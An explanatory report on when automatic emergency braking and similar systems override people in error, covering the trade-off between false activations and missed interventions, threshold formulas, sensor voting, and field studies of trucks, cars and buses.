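# Costs and accountability when autonomous systems override humans in error

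## What does it mean for a machine to override a person in error?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car or truck when it calculates that a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. On May 31, 2018, a driver in Palm Coast, Florida, was traveling at about 50 mph on a four-lane road in a 2018 Nissan Rogue. There were no cars behind, and the nearest one ahead was about a mile away. The car beeped twice and came to a complete stop, though the driver had not touched the brake. The dealer later found nothing wrong and could not reproduce the problem. The account comes from *Petition for Defect Investigation of Nissan Rogue Emergency Braking* (2019), in which the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate. NHTSA, which sets US vehicle safety standards and investigates defects, agreed that September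 and cited the Palm Coast complaint among its evidence in *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019).

Cars are one of several settings in which a machine has authority to act against a person's wishes or stop a person from acting. Software in an airliner can move the controls by itself, a hospital's ordering system can refuse a doctor's prescription, and an online service can close a customer's account. People give machines this authority because drivers look away from the road and doctors misread doses. But the machines also make mistakes, either by failing to act when they should or by acting when they should not.

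### Override and its two errors

An override occurs when a machine acts without or against a person's command, or prevents the command from taking effect. The term does not imply blame. A car that brakes for a child its driver has not seen has overridden the driver, and nearly everyone would want it to. Carmakers also use "override" when a driver stops the machine, though "cancel" is clearer for that. For example, Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Update Notification Letter* (2019) told dealers that a driver "can always override the AEB system by pressing the accelerator."

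An override becomes an error when nothing warranted it, and the failure to override is an error when acting would have prevented harm.

| | The machine acts | The machine stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | Warranted intervention: the car brakes before it reaches a stopped truck | Missed intervention (a false negative): the car runs into the truck without braking |
| **No danger** | Wrongful intervention (a false positive): the car brakes on a clear road | Warranted inaction: the car drives on |

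A wrongful intervention by an automatic braking system also goes by the name of false activation.

Real cases are harder to classify than the table suggests. One Rogue owner in Canton, Michigan, complained that the car had twice braked by itself on the approach to a highway bridge, and that Nissan's engineers had said the system was working as intended. Even if the engineers were right about the design, the braking was a wrongful intervention, because the test is whether there was a danger on the road, and meeting a specification doesn't show that there was.

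Errors of timing are harder to judge. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled vehicles whose collision-avoidance software could brake earlier than drivers expected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, the camera software was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes. When a car brakes early, there may well be a vehicle ahead, and the driver may have meant to brake a second later. Whether the machine erred then depends on what the driver would have done, which nobody can observe once the car has braked.

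### Three forms of override

The simplest form of override is acting without a command, as when automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes though the driver has not asked it to. The driver can usually undo this within moments by pressing the accelerator, but the driver behind may have even less time to react.

A machine can also cancel a person's command. A car may ignore the accelerator because its sensors detect a wall ahead, or a hospital computer may reject a prescription because the dose exceeds a limit. In *Lisa Bowen*, the English coroner Travers (2025) described a fatal example involving anti-lock brakes. These brakes release pressure on a wheel that is about to lock so that the car does not skid. Bowen was driving a Toyota Corolla on the M25 motorway in January 2022 when a rear tire deflated and, some miles later, came apart. She moved onto the hard shoulder and pressed the brake pedal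 five more times, with increasing force. The car barely slowed, and it hit a stationary lorry at 37.9 mph.

The wheel without its tire had been spinning much faster than the other three. The anti-lock system treated the difference as a sign that those three were locking, and released their brake pressure each time Bowen braked. Travers found that the system had worked as designed, and that its designers had not accounted for a tire coming off while the car was moving. He concluded that with effective brakes the car would have had the time and distance to stop.

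Bowen's death also shows that "danger" in the table has to mean the specific danger the machine is meant to prevent. She was in great danger from the lorry, but anti-lock brakes exist to prevent locked wheels, and no wheel was locked. Releasing the brakes was therefore a wrongful intervention. Pressing harder did not help her, since the machine was canceling that command.

The remaining form is the lockout, in which the machine refuses access before the person can give any command that counts. An alcohol interlock, for instance, keeps an engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test, so a faulty reading can strand a sober driver. A company's fraud software may close an honest customer's account. Lockouts rarely injure anyone within seconds, as automatic brakes can, but they may last for days or months. The person has no pedal or similar control to override the machine and must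 rely on whoever runs it to correct the error.

### How automatic emergency braking works

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* is the rule that established FMVSS 127, the 2024 US standard requiring automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new light vehicles. It treats AEB as a combination of three functions: a warning to the driver, automatic braking if the driver does not respond, and extra braking force if the driver responds too weakly. For any of these, the system must first detect something to respond to.

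Automatic emergency braking first has to sense what is ahead. Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that cars do this with a forward-facing camera, radar or both. The camera is good at identifying objects, while radar is good at measuring how far away they are and how fast the gap is closing.

Next the software classifies what the sensors have detected and works out whether it lies in the car's path. Many false activations start at this step. Metal reflects radar strongly, whether it is part of a truck or a harmless roadside structure, and the Center for Auto Safety found railroad tracks, bridges, traffic lights and parking structures among the apparent triggers in Rogue complaints. Several owners mentioned slopes, where a sensor fixed to the car may point at something above or below the car's route. NHTSA has reproduced one such error on a test track.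 Its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023) reports that a Freightliner Cascadia truck braked hard when it detected a steel trench plate, the kind of sheet that road crews lay over a hole. Daimler Trucks, the manufacturer, replied that the plate did not represent real-world driving. A driver in Manassas, Virginia, had similarly complained that a Rogue stopped abruptly as it approached a metal surface on a private driveway.

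The software estimates the time to collision with an object in the car's path, which is the number of seconds until impact if neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. In the simplest case, this is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car at 50 mph covers 22.4 meters a second, so it would hit a stationary car 50 meters ahead in about 2.2 seconds. If the car ahead is moving at 30 mph in the same direction, the gap closes at only 20 mph and the time rises to 5.6 seconds.

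AEB always acts on a forecast, because it has to brake while the driver might still avoid the collision. Suppose that hard braking on a dry road slows a car by 8 meters per second every second. From 50 mph, the car needs about 31 meters to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds at constant speed. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the system must therefore brake at least 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact, compared with 0.7 seconds at 25 mph. In that interval, an alert driver might still steer around the obstacle. The system's makers have to choose an intervention threshold, the probability of danger above which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but also causes more false activations.

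The car responds more strongly as the time to collision shrinks. It first warns the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration, and brakes if that fails. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler, lists the levels in the company's trucks as a visual or audible warning, partial braking and full braking. If the driver brakes too gently, the system adds force.

The last stage, release, gets too little attention. The system may release the brakes when the hazard clears or when the driver cancels the braking, usually by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA asked Daimler how far the driver must press the pedal, whether the driver must first lift off it completely, and whether the truck may keep holding its brakes after it has stopped. These details can determine what happens to the traffic behind the truck.

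A warranted intervention can become wrongful as it continues. PropertyCasualty360's *Plaintiff's attorney expects more trucking crash mitigation technology failure lawsuits* (2023) describes a crash on Interstate 285 in Georgia, where a van pulled in front of a tractor-trailer and slowed for an exit. The truck's emergency braking engaged and, according to the defense, brought the truck to a complete stop in the road. The driver pressed the accelerator, but with only 16% of the force needed to shut the braking off, according to the recorder data cited by the lawyer for the man who then hit the truck. The van was a real hazard, so the first moments of braking may have been warranted, but holding the brakes until the truck stood still in moving traffic is much harder to defend.

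### Emergency braking and cruise control

Drivers call any unexpected braking with no hazard ahead "phantom braking", and two different systems can cause it. Adaptive cruise control is a convenience feature. The driver switches it on and sets a speed, and the car slows to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) doesn't have to be switched on for each trip, and it monitors for collisions whether or not cruise control is in use.

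In June 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of unwanted braking in 2021–2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. The braking occurred only with cruise control or Tesla's more advanced driver assistance engaged, and NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) calls it "separate and distinct" from automatic emergency braking (AEB). In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. The cars did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that doing so did not mean it had found no defect existed.

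That is much less severe than a full stop at 50 mph, but cruise control's errors may not all be that mild. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deadly US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary, so the reports do not establish whether the software stopped them.

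Both kinds of braking are overrides. A driver who sets cruise control to 70 mph on an empty road has given a command, and a car that slows to 50 has departed from it. But this driver chose to hand over the speed and can take it back by switching the feature off, whereas AEB steps in when the driver has handed over nothing. Anyone counting errors needs to know which system acted, and this can be hard to tell from the driver's seat. AEB in the Teslas came with audible and visual collision warnings, which are a useful clue. The vehicle's stored data can be a better guide, and NHTSA asked Daimler to name the system that had commanded the braking in each recorded event. Complaints alone may not settle the question. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reported that when eleven drivers filed a legal complaint over phantom braking in cars fitted with AEB,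 the Transport Ministry was still investigating whether software or sensors were at fault.

### Why the two errors leave different traces

A wrongful intervention happens at a specific time and place, the vehicle may store a record of it, and the driver knows that the car did something nobody asked for. If someone is hurt, that person can be identified and can point to a cause. Consumer Reports noted that the reports behind the Hyundai recall included four crashes in which another vehicle had struck a Hyundai from behind. Some of these errors still go undetected, as the dealer's fruitless inspection in Palm Coast suggests, even though there is a specific event to look for.

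When the machine does not brake, there is no braking event to store. The driver has usually failed to brake too, and that error alone is enough to explain the crash, so few people will ask why the car did nothing. Records that might answer that question may not exist. In its report on crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, pointed to a lack of federal data-recording requirements for partly automated driving.

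*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people assign blame in the two situations. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one of the two erred, by swerving off a safe course, participants blamed that driver, with no significant difference between human and machine. When both failed to act, participants blamed the machine less than the human. They also blamed it less than a machine that made the same mistake driving alone. In one study, the machine's average blame rating was 48.5 as the human's backup and 75.6 in a fully autonomous car. The scenarios were simplified, and the effect disappeared in a further study where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

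A real crash followed the same pattern. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when, in the company's words, "neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed" the white side of a truck against a bright sky. Awad and colleagues observed that press attention focused on the driver and on an unsubstantiated rumor that he had been watching a film.

This imbalance can distort any judgment based on complaints and lawsuits, since both will overrepresent wrongful interventions. Missed interventions show up mainly in statistics. NHTSA estimates that its AEB standard will save at least 362 lives a year, but none of the people saved will know it, so none will ask a regulator for more sensitive brakes. Avnish Dalal, the man who hit the truck on Interstate 285, suffered a traumatic brain injury and could sue. He won a $16.6 million verdict against the trucking company, although the jury put 40% of the fault on him.

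Regulators, manufacturers and courts must therefore decide how to weigh the harm that a machine with the power to override people does by acting wrongly against the harm it allows by not acting. They must also decide whether the maker, the operator, or the person whom the machine overrode or failed to protect should pay for each kind of harm.

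## Why does cutting one kind of error raise the other?

Since lowering the intervention threshold trades missed interventions for wrongful ones, the best setting depends on how much harm each error does.

### The threshold formula

Suppose that a wrongful intervention costs Cw, a missed intervention costs Cm, and the probability of danger is p. If the machine acts, it errs only when there is no danger, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × Cw. If it stays idle, it errs only when there is danger, at an expected cost of p × Cm. Acting is the cheaper choice when

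p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cw,

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the machine should act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the machine should act once the probability of danger reaches 1/101, or about 1%. Even though this is the best available rule, a car that follows it will brake unnecessarily about 99 times in 100 when the probability is right at the threshold.

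Pauker and Kassirer derived the formula for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, with Cm as B and Cw as H. Because B is a net benefit, Cm includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, so it is smaller when braking can soften a collision but not avoid it.

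Doctors can also order a test before deciding whether to treat, so *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, which separate withholding treatment, testing first, and treating at once. A car can wait for another sensor reading, but at 100 km/h (62 mph) it travels 2.8 meters every tenth of a second.

### Why most alarms can be false

Emergencies are rare among the situations that a car's software assesses. Suppose that one situation in 100,000 is an emergency, and that the software detects 99% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless situations. Ten million situations will include 100 emergencies. The car brakes in 99 of them and misses one, but it also brakes in about 10,000 harmless situations, so only about 1 activation in 100 is justified.

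High accuracy can be misleading. In an invented example, a machine faces 100 emergencies and 10 million harmless situations, and it responds correctly in 99% of the emergencies and 99.9% of the harmless situations. If each wrongful intervention counts as one unit of harm and each missed emergency as 100, the machine prevents 9,900 units by detecting 99 emergencies but causes 10,000 through false alarms. It therefore does slightly more harm than having no machine at all. Perfect detection would prevent only another 100 units, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would prevent about 9,000.

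The effect of a given error rate also depends on what counts as a situation. If the software assessed the road ten times a second and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of those assessments, the car would brake unnecessarily every 100 seconds on average. A usable system needs a far lower rate per assessment.

This helps explain why carmakers are so wary of false alarms. According to *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a proposal from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, carmakers tune automatic emergency braking (AEB) to have extremely few false positives and accept a higher rate of misses as a result.

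Cutting one kind of error raises the other because dangerous and safe situations can produce similar signals. Stopped trucks usually produce strong signals and empty roads weak ones, but a steel plate in the road may produce a stronger signal than a dark car in heavy rain. If the threshold is high enough for the system to ignore the plate, the system will also ignore the car. With the same sensors and software, moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

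*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports both errors for a backup braking system. In simulated trials where something crossed the car's path, the system braked wrongly in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases (1.12%) and failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided (about 24%). The designers accepted many of those misses to keep false alarms down. In some cases they required several urgent scans in a row before braking, because they assumed the main driving software would already have dealt with an object that had been visible for a while.

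In the same study, the system's miss rate was much lower when the car ahead braked. It missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But that part of the simulation included only 18 cases in which no braking was needed, and the system braked in four of them. We can't tell much about a system from a very low miss rate until it has also been tested in many harmless situations.

### When the driver could still steer away

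Even with perfect sensors, a conflict would remain, because a driver can often still avoid an obstacle when it is too late for braking alone to work.

A car traveling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing by v gives the latest time to collision at which it can begin braking and still stop short of a stationary car:

v/(2a).

If a is 9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road and slightly stronger than the 8 m/s² in the earlier example, the car must start braking at least 0.6 seconds before impact at 40 km/h (25 mph) and 1.5 seconds before at 100 km/h.

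Swerving is different because the time it takes does not depend on the car's forward speed. A car that accelerates sideways at a rate b moves ½bt² to the side in t seconds, so moving 2 meters at 7 m/s² takes √(2 × 2/7), or about 0.76 seconds.

| Speed | Latest moment to brake | Latest moment to swerve | Time in which the car must already be braking but the driver could still swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
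| 40 km/h | 0.62 s | 0.76 s | None |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.76 s | Almost none |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s | 0.76 s | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.76 s | 0.8 s |
| 120 km/h | 1.85 s | 0.76 s | 1.1 s |

Above roughly 50 km/h (31 mph), a machine can prevent the collision by braking only if it starts while the driver could still steer clear. At 100 km/h this period lasts 0.8 seconds, and the car covers about 22 meters in that time. A driver who was about to change lanes will see the braking as a mistake. But if the makers delay braking until the driver can no longer steer clear, a driver who has not noticed the obstacle will hit it at about 71 km/h.

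In *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, a presentation from Germany's federal highway research institute, Seiniger (2021) favors delaying automatic braking because the system cannot reliably detect what the driver intends. He considers it safe to intervene once the driver can no longer avoid the collision by steering, which he puts at about one second before impact for cars and two for trucks. He concludes that regulators can require intervention only within those times.

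The original text of *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) is consistent with this approach. It required automatic emergency braking (AEB) in passenger cars to avoid a stationary car completely only up to about 40 km/h, and it still allowed a car travelling at 60 km/h to hit one at 35 km/h. In the United States, NHTSA requires cars to avoid all contact in tests at up to 100 km/h, which carmakers have contested.

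The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, that the road is dry and the obstacle stationary, and that the driver starts a perfect swerve at the last possible moment. It ignores the need to straighten up afterward and whether there is space to swerve into. *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, by Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, used more realistic assumptions. It assumed that the brakes took 0.065 seconds to respond and another 0.4 seconds to reach full force, and it required the simulated car to complete a controlled lane change.

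Both maneuvers then had to start earlier. At 60 km/h, braking had to start at least 1.09 seconds before impact and steering at least 1.01 seconds. But the speed at which steering became the better choice barely changed. Braking was better up to 50 km/h and steering was better above 60. If the stationary car blocked only half of the lane, steering was already better at 50 km/h. The simple formula gets the crossover speed about right because it underestimates both times.

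If the road offers half the grip, braking takes twice as long but swerving only 1.4 times as long, and the crossover speed falls to about 35 km/h. The right moment to intervene also depends on how the car is already turning. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues, 2023) compared four mathematical models of a steering car, the simplest of which treated the car as a single point, as the calculation above does. Only the most detailed model fully accounted for the car's turning, and the other three misjudged when to intervene under some conditions. A system that relies on too simple a model may brake too early or too late even when its sensor readings are accurate.

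### Better sensors and steering-aware software

Better sensors can reduce both errors because they separate dangerous situations from harmless ones more clearly. But according to Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a collision warning may prove unnecessary either because the sensor identified a hazard that does not exist or because the situation changed and a real hazard is no longer a threat. A better sensor can prevent the misidentification, but it can't tell whether a pedestrian walking toward the road will stop at the curb.

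Braking software can partly allow for what the driver may do. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, compared a basic braking algorithm with one that waits as long as the driver could still steer away comfortably. They applied both to 131 near-crashes recorded in ordinary American cars. The drivers had avoided a collision in all of them, so any automatic braking counted as a false positive. The basic algorithm braked in 28 of these events. The steering-aware algorithm braked in 24.8, an average over different positions of the cars in their lanes.

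The researchers then removed the drivers' own braking, as if each driver had been asleep, so that all 131 events became crashes. 12 crashes remained with the basic algorithm and 19.9 with the steering-aware one. By waiting, the steering-aware algorithm had prevented about 3 wrongful interventions in the earlier simulations, but it allowed about 8 more crashes in these.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many drivers fail to react. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful intervention, and every remaining crash counts as a full miss, waiting is better only if fewer than about 4 in 1,000 drivers in such situations would do nothing. The real threshold would be somewhat higher, since even late braking makes a crash less severe. The sample is small, but it suggests that deferring to the driver can do serious harm.

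The machine could also steer. In simulations for *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), strategies that included steering avoided 81% of collisions, compared with 45% for an emergency stop alone, which avoided none above about 56 km/h. However, a wrongful swerve could put the car in the path of other traffic, and is likely to be more dangerous than wrongful braking. One of the algorithms in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) limits this risk by steering only when braking can no longer avoid the crash.

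### Braking gently first

The algorithms in that study also brake in stages, first at 4 m/s² and then at 9 m/s² if the danger grows. One second of the gentler braking slows a car from 100 km/h to about 86 km/h, so the hard braking that follows needs 31 meters to stop the car instead of 43.

Gentle braking changes the harms weighed in the threshold formula. Suppose it does a tenth of the harm of hard braking when it is wrong, and prevents half of the harm of a miss when it is right. If a miss still does 100 times as much harm as wrongful hard braking, the machine should start to brake gently when the probability of danger passes 0.2%. It should switch to hard braking only above 1.8%, because gentle braking already prevents half of the harm. A machine that can only brake hard should do so above 1%. The milder option therefore lets the machine act sooner and brake hard less often.

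Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticize automatic emergency braking for relying on time to collision, which can be very long even when two cars are dangerously close. If a car at 36 km/h follows another that is 0.01 meters per second slower, a system that brakes two seconds before impact would not respond until the gap was 2 centimeters. They propose that the car brake gently as soon as it is too close to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard. Gentle braking would make a false detection less dangerous, so manufacturers could tune the system to miss fewer hazards.

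The company proposing the system estimates that it would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, based on assumptions about how well the sensors work. The system would also intervene far more often. Many drivers follow too closely every day without crashing, and they might regard each gentle correction as wrongful. Even if each false activation did a tenth as much harm, ten times as many would leave the total harm unchanged.

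### Letting several channels vote

A machine can also combine several channels, each with its own sensor or software, and act only when a set number of them vote to. Each channel misses a danger with probability m and raises a false alarm with probability f. If the channels' errors are independent, their probabilities multiply. The table uses the earlier example's figures, where m is 1%, f is 0.1%, and one situation in 100,000 is an emergency. It gives the total harm over ten million situations, counting a wrongful intervention as one unit and a miss as 100. With no machine, the total would be 10,000 units.

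| Who must vote to act | Miss rate | False-action rate | Activations that are justified | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1% (m) | 0.1% (f) | 1% | 10,100 |
| Either of two | 0.01% (m²) | 0.2% (2f − f²) | 0.5% | 20,000 |
| Both of two | 1.99% (2m − m²) | 0.0001% (f²) | 91% | 210 |
| Two of three | 0.03% (3m² − 2m³) | 0.0003% (3f² − 2f³) | 77% | 33 |

Letting either of two channels act almost eliminates misses but doubles the false alarms, which are the larger problem when danger is rare. Requiring both channels to agree has the opposite effect. Adding a third channel and acting when any two agree is the only one of these arrangements that reduces both errors compared with a single channel, because one faulty channel can't trigger the brakes or prevent them from working.

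Each channel in a voting system still needs a threshold. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a both-of-two system, in which radar finds a possible obstacle and a camera must confirm it. The system braked in all 33 staged threats. It also braked in all three sessions without a threat, because its designers had set the camera's threshold low to miss almost nothing. They expect a higher threshold to prevent many of the false triggers but cause some misses. Three sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a second channel offers little protection against false braking if it confirms nearly everything.

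The figures in the table also depend heavily on the channels making errors independently, which real channels rarely do. Two cameras can face the same low sun, and three programs may have learned from the same flawed images. If a tenth of each channel's errors come from causes that affect all the channels at once, false actions under two-of-three voting rise from about 30 to 1,000 in ten million situations, and the share of activations that are justified falls from 77% to 9%. Misses rise about fourfold. Adding more channels would not help much, since the shared errors remain however many channels vote.

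Using different kinds of sensor reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because no number of sensors detecting what is on the road can establish what the driver will do next. A radar and a camera may both correctly detect a car parked on the outside of a bend. If both channels then extrapolate the driver's path in a straight line, both will predict a collision that is not going to happen. The same applies when a driver is about to change lanes at 100 km/h.

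### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up harms as if it did not matter who bears them. That is easier to defend in medicine, where the same patient faces both the untreated disease and the side effects of needless treatment. The patient's own values can then determine how much each harm counts. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it compared with the disease, so doubling the weight doubles the threshold.

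On the road, the two errors often hurt different people. AEB mainly protects the people in the car and those in front of it, while a false activation endangers whoever is behind. The driver behind gains little from the system and had no say in its threshold.

A maker may have to pay for most of the harm its brakes cause but little of the harm they fail to prevent, because wrongful interventions leave clearer traces than missed ones. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a wrongful intervention, but the maker bears only a tenth of the cost of misses and the full cost of wrongful interventions. The cheapest threshold for the maker is then 9%, although the best one for everybody together is 1%.

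The formula also treats harm the machine causes by acting as equal to harm it allows by not acting, and many people would reject that. A driver hit from behind after a false activation may have been safe until the machine braked, whereas a danger the machine misses came from somewhere else. But an injury is just as serious when the machine only failed to prevent it. The makers also choose the threshold and can foresee that a higher one will mean more misses, so it is hard to say they merely let those misses happen.

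Anyone who thinks harm the system causes is worse than harm it fails to prevent can multiply Cw by a weight. A weight of ten raises the threshold from 1% to 9%, the same threshold as for the maker that bears only a tenth of the cost of misses. A regulator who knew only the threshold could not tell whether the maker had acted on a moral principle or ignored costs that other people bear.

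## How often do automatic brakes act in error, and what harm follows?

To choose a sensible threshold, a maker or regulator needs to know how often automatic brakes act in error and how much harm that causes. Researchers have measured this by recording vehicles in ordinary use. Regulators have relied mostly on complaints, which are easier to collect but much harder to interpret.

### Trucks on their usual routes

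The most detailed count comes from *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016). The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted 150 tractor-trailers from seven US companies with data recorders and with cameras that filmed the road ahead and the driver's face. Between 2013 and 2015, the study recorded about 85,000 hours and more than 3 million miles of driving by 169 drivers on their normal commercial routes. Each truck had one of two braking systems then on the market, Meritor WABCO's OnGuard or Bendix's Wingman Advanced. Both used a radar on the front bumper and could apply up to two-thirds of the truck's braking power.

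*Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, by Svenson, Grove and colleagues, describes a review of all 264 times the trucks braked automatically. Some activations came in a real emergency, when the driver had to brake or steer at once. Others were "advisory", meaning a real vehicle was in the truck's path but the driver did not yet need to react. The researchers called an activation false only if the system had responded to something outside the truck's path, such as an overpass, a road sign or a vehicle in another lane. They did not disclose which supplier was Company A and which was Company B.

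| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving | 38,605 | 11,758 |
| Automatic braking activations | 234 | 30 |
| Real emergency | 31% | 60% |
| Advisory | 68% | 13% |
| False | 0.4% (1 activation) | 27% (8 activations) |
| Hours of driving per false activation | 38,605 | About 1,470 |
| Average speed lost in a false activation | None | 2.9 mph |
| Average speed lost in a real emergency | 8.9 mph | 11.1 mph |

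Nine of the 264 activations, or about 3%, were false, and eight of those nine were among Company B's 30 activations. Because that sample is small, the true share of Company B's activations that are false could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. At the trucks' average speed, Company B's rate works out to one false activation every 40,000 to 50,000 miles.

The false activations were mild. Company B's lasted 0.29 seconds on average, compared with 1.87 seconds in a real emergency. Company A's only false activation lasted a tenth of a second, and the truck sped up slightly during it because the driver kept pressing the accelerator. Even so, Svenson and colleagues warn that automatic braking with no hazard ahead could itself create a dangerous situation.

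Company B looks much worse on these figures, but the ranking reverses if advisory activations also count as errors. Arguably they should, since nothing yet required the truck to brake. On that count, Company A's trucks braked without need in 68% of their activations and Company B's in 40%. Company A's trucks also did so more often, about once in 240 hours of driving compared with once in 980. Part of that difference may come from the drivers, since one person accounted for 64 of Company A's activations, none of them false.

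Advisory braking also slowed the trucks more than false braking did, by 4.8 mph on average for Company A and 6.0 mph for Company B. These figures may include some braking by the drivers. In 81% of the advisory activations, the truck was approaching or passing a slower vehicle, and the driver generally seemed aware of it. Premature braking for real vehicles was therefore probably a bigger problem for traffic behind these trucks than braking for overpasses.

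The number of false activations stayed low because these first-generation systems could brake only for moving vehicles. For a stationary object, they only sounded an alert. The trucks gave 8,604 of these alerts, and 97% to 98% of those the researchers checked were false. Overpasses, overhead signs and guardrails on bends often triggered the false alerts.

If the trucks had braked at every such alert, false activations would have outnumbered braking in real emergencies by about 90 to 1. A maker would surely require stronger evidence for braking than for a warning, so the real ratio would be lower. A truck that ignores stationary objects won't brake for overpasses and signs, but it will also run into a stopped car without braking. By the time Svenson and colleagues wrote, suppliers had begun selling truck systems that could brake for stationary objects. This reduces those failures to brake,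 but it also means that overpasses and signs can trigger the brakes by mistake.

### General Motors cars

Cars are harder to study in this way because there are so many of them and their automatic brakes act so rarely. A team from the University of Michigan and General Motors got around this by collecting data through OnStar, GM's in-car communications service. *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,021 Cadillacs from model year 2015 that were driven nearly 12 million miles in a year.

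The Cadillacs' emergency systems acted about once every 10,000 miles. In 78% of these events the car braked automatically, in 21% it added force to the driver's braking, and in 1% it did both. More than half of the events lasted 0.08 seconds or less and happened at 10 mph or less, so the driver may have noticed only a warning light.

Longer events at higher speeds occurred about once every 32,000 miles, and 65% of the cars never had one. When the car braked by itself in these events, it lost an average of 0.5 mph. In the ten events that combined automatic braking with extra force, it lost an average of 16.2 mph.

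The researchers had no video, so they could not check what was in front of the car. Instead, they looked for places where the systems had acted more than once, reasoning that a bridge or sign that triggers the brakes will do so repeatedly. They found 55 such places. Nearly 90% of these cases happened at low speed, generally in driveways and parking lots, and no two cars had reacted at the same spot. Flannagan and colleagues concluded that unwanted braking caused by features of a location did not appear to be a significant issue.

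That test was weak, though. With about a thousand cars spread across 46 states, two would rarely pass under the same bridge, and the test would miss a false activation that happened only once in a given place. The study is more useful for setting an upper limit. Even if all the longer events were false activations, these cars braked wrongly for a noticeable time at most once every 32,000 miles.

Wrongful interventions can also do harm indirectly, by leading drivers to turn the system off. The Cadillac drivers kept full automatic braking on for 96% of their driving time, so few seem to have found it intolerable. The truck drivers could not turn off their automatic brakes, but those with lane-departure warnings could press a button to silence them for 15 minutes. About 13% of these drivers pressed it more than twice an hour. Some kept the warnings off almost permanently, and others silenced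 them while a colleague was asleep in the cab.

### City buses in London

*Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a 2026 master's thesis by Gong and Wang at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, found a far higher share of false activations. Gong and Wang analyzed 3,160 recordings from 20 Volvo buses on London routes between December 2023 and May 2026. After excluding weak braking and speeds of 10 km/h or less, they classified 63 (51%) of the remaining 123 automatic braking events as false.

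Only one of the 123 events had video, so the classification relies on two rules. An event was classified as false if the time to collision was above a threshold, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the system's activation. The threshold is 1.4 seconds at speeds up to about 30 km/h and rises with speed above that.

The rule about the driver is a poor test of danger. Automatic braking is most valuable when a driver has not seen a pedestrian and so does not brake, yet the rule counts that intervention as false. The rule can also count false interventions as true. In 60 events the radar was tracking nothing ahead of the bus, but Gong and Wang classified 43 of these as true because the driver was braking, which city bus drivers do often, even when there is nothing to hit.

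The result depends heavily on the rules. Without the rule about the driver, 42 events (34%) remain false. If every event in which the radar tracked nothing also counts as false, the total rises to 102 (83%). This higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, because some of those events may have involved a real pedestrian whom the radar had lost.

Three buses produced 44 of the 63 false events, while five others had automatic braking events but no false ones. Some buses may have had badly adjusted sensors or run on more difficult routes, in which case the average is weak evidence about the system's design.

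Gong and Wang describe the recordings as "shadow-mode" data, which show what the software detected and requested but may not match what happens when it fully controls the brakes. For these reasons, comparing their 51% with the 3% from the American trucks does not show that buses do worse.

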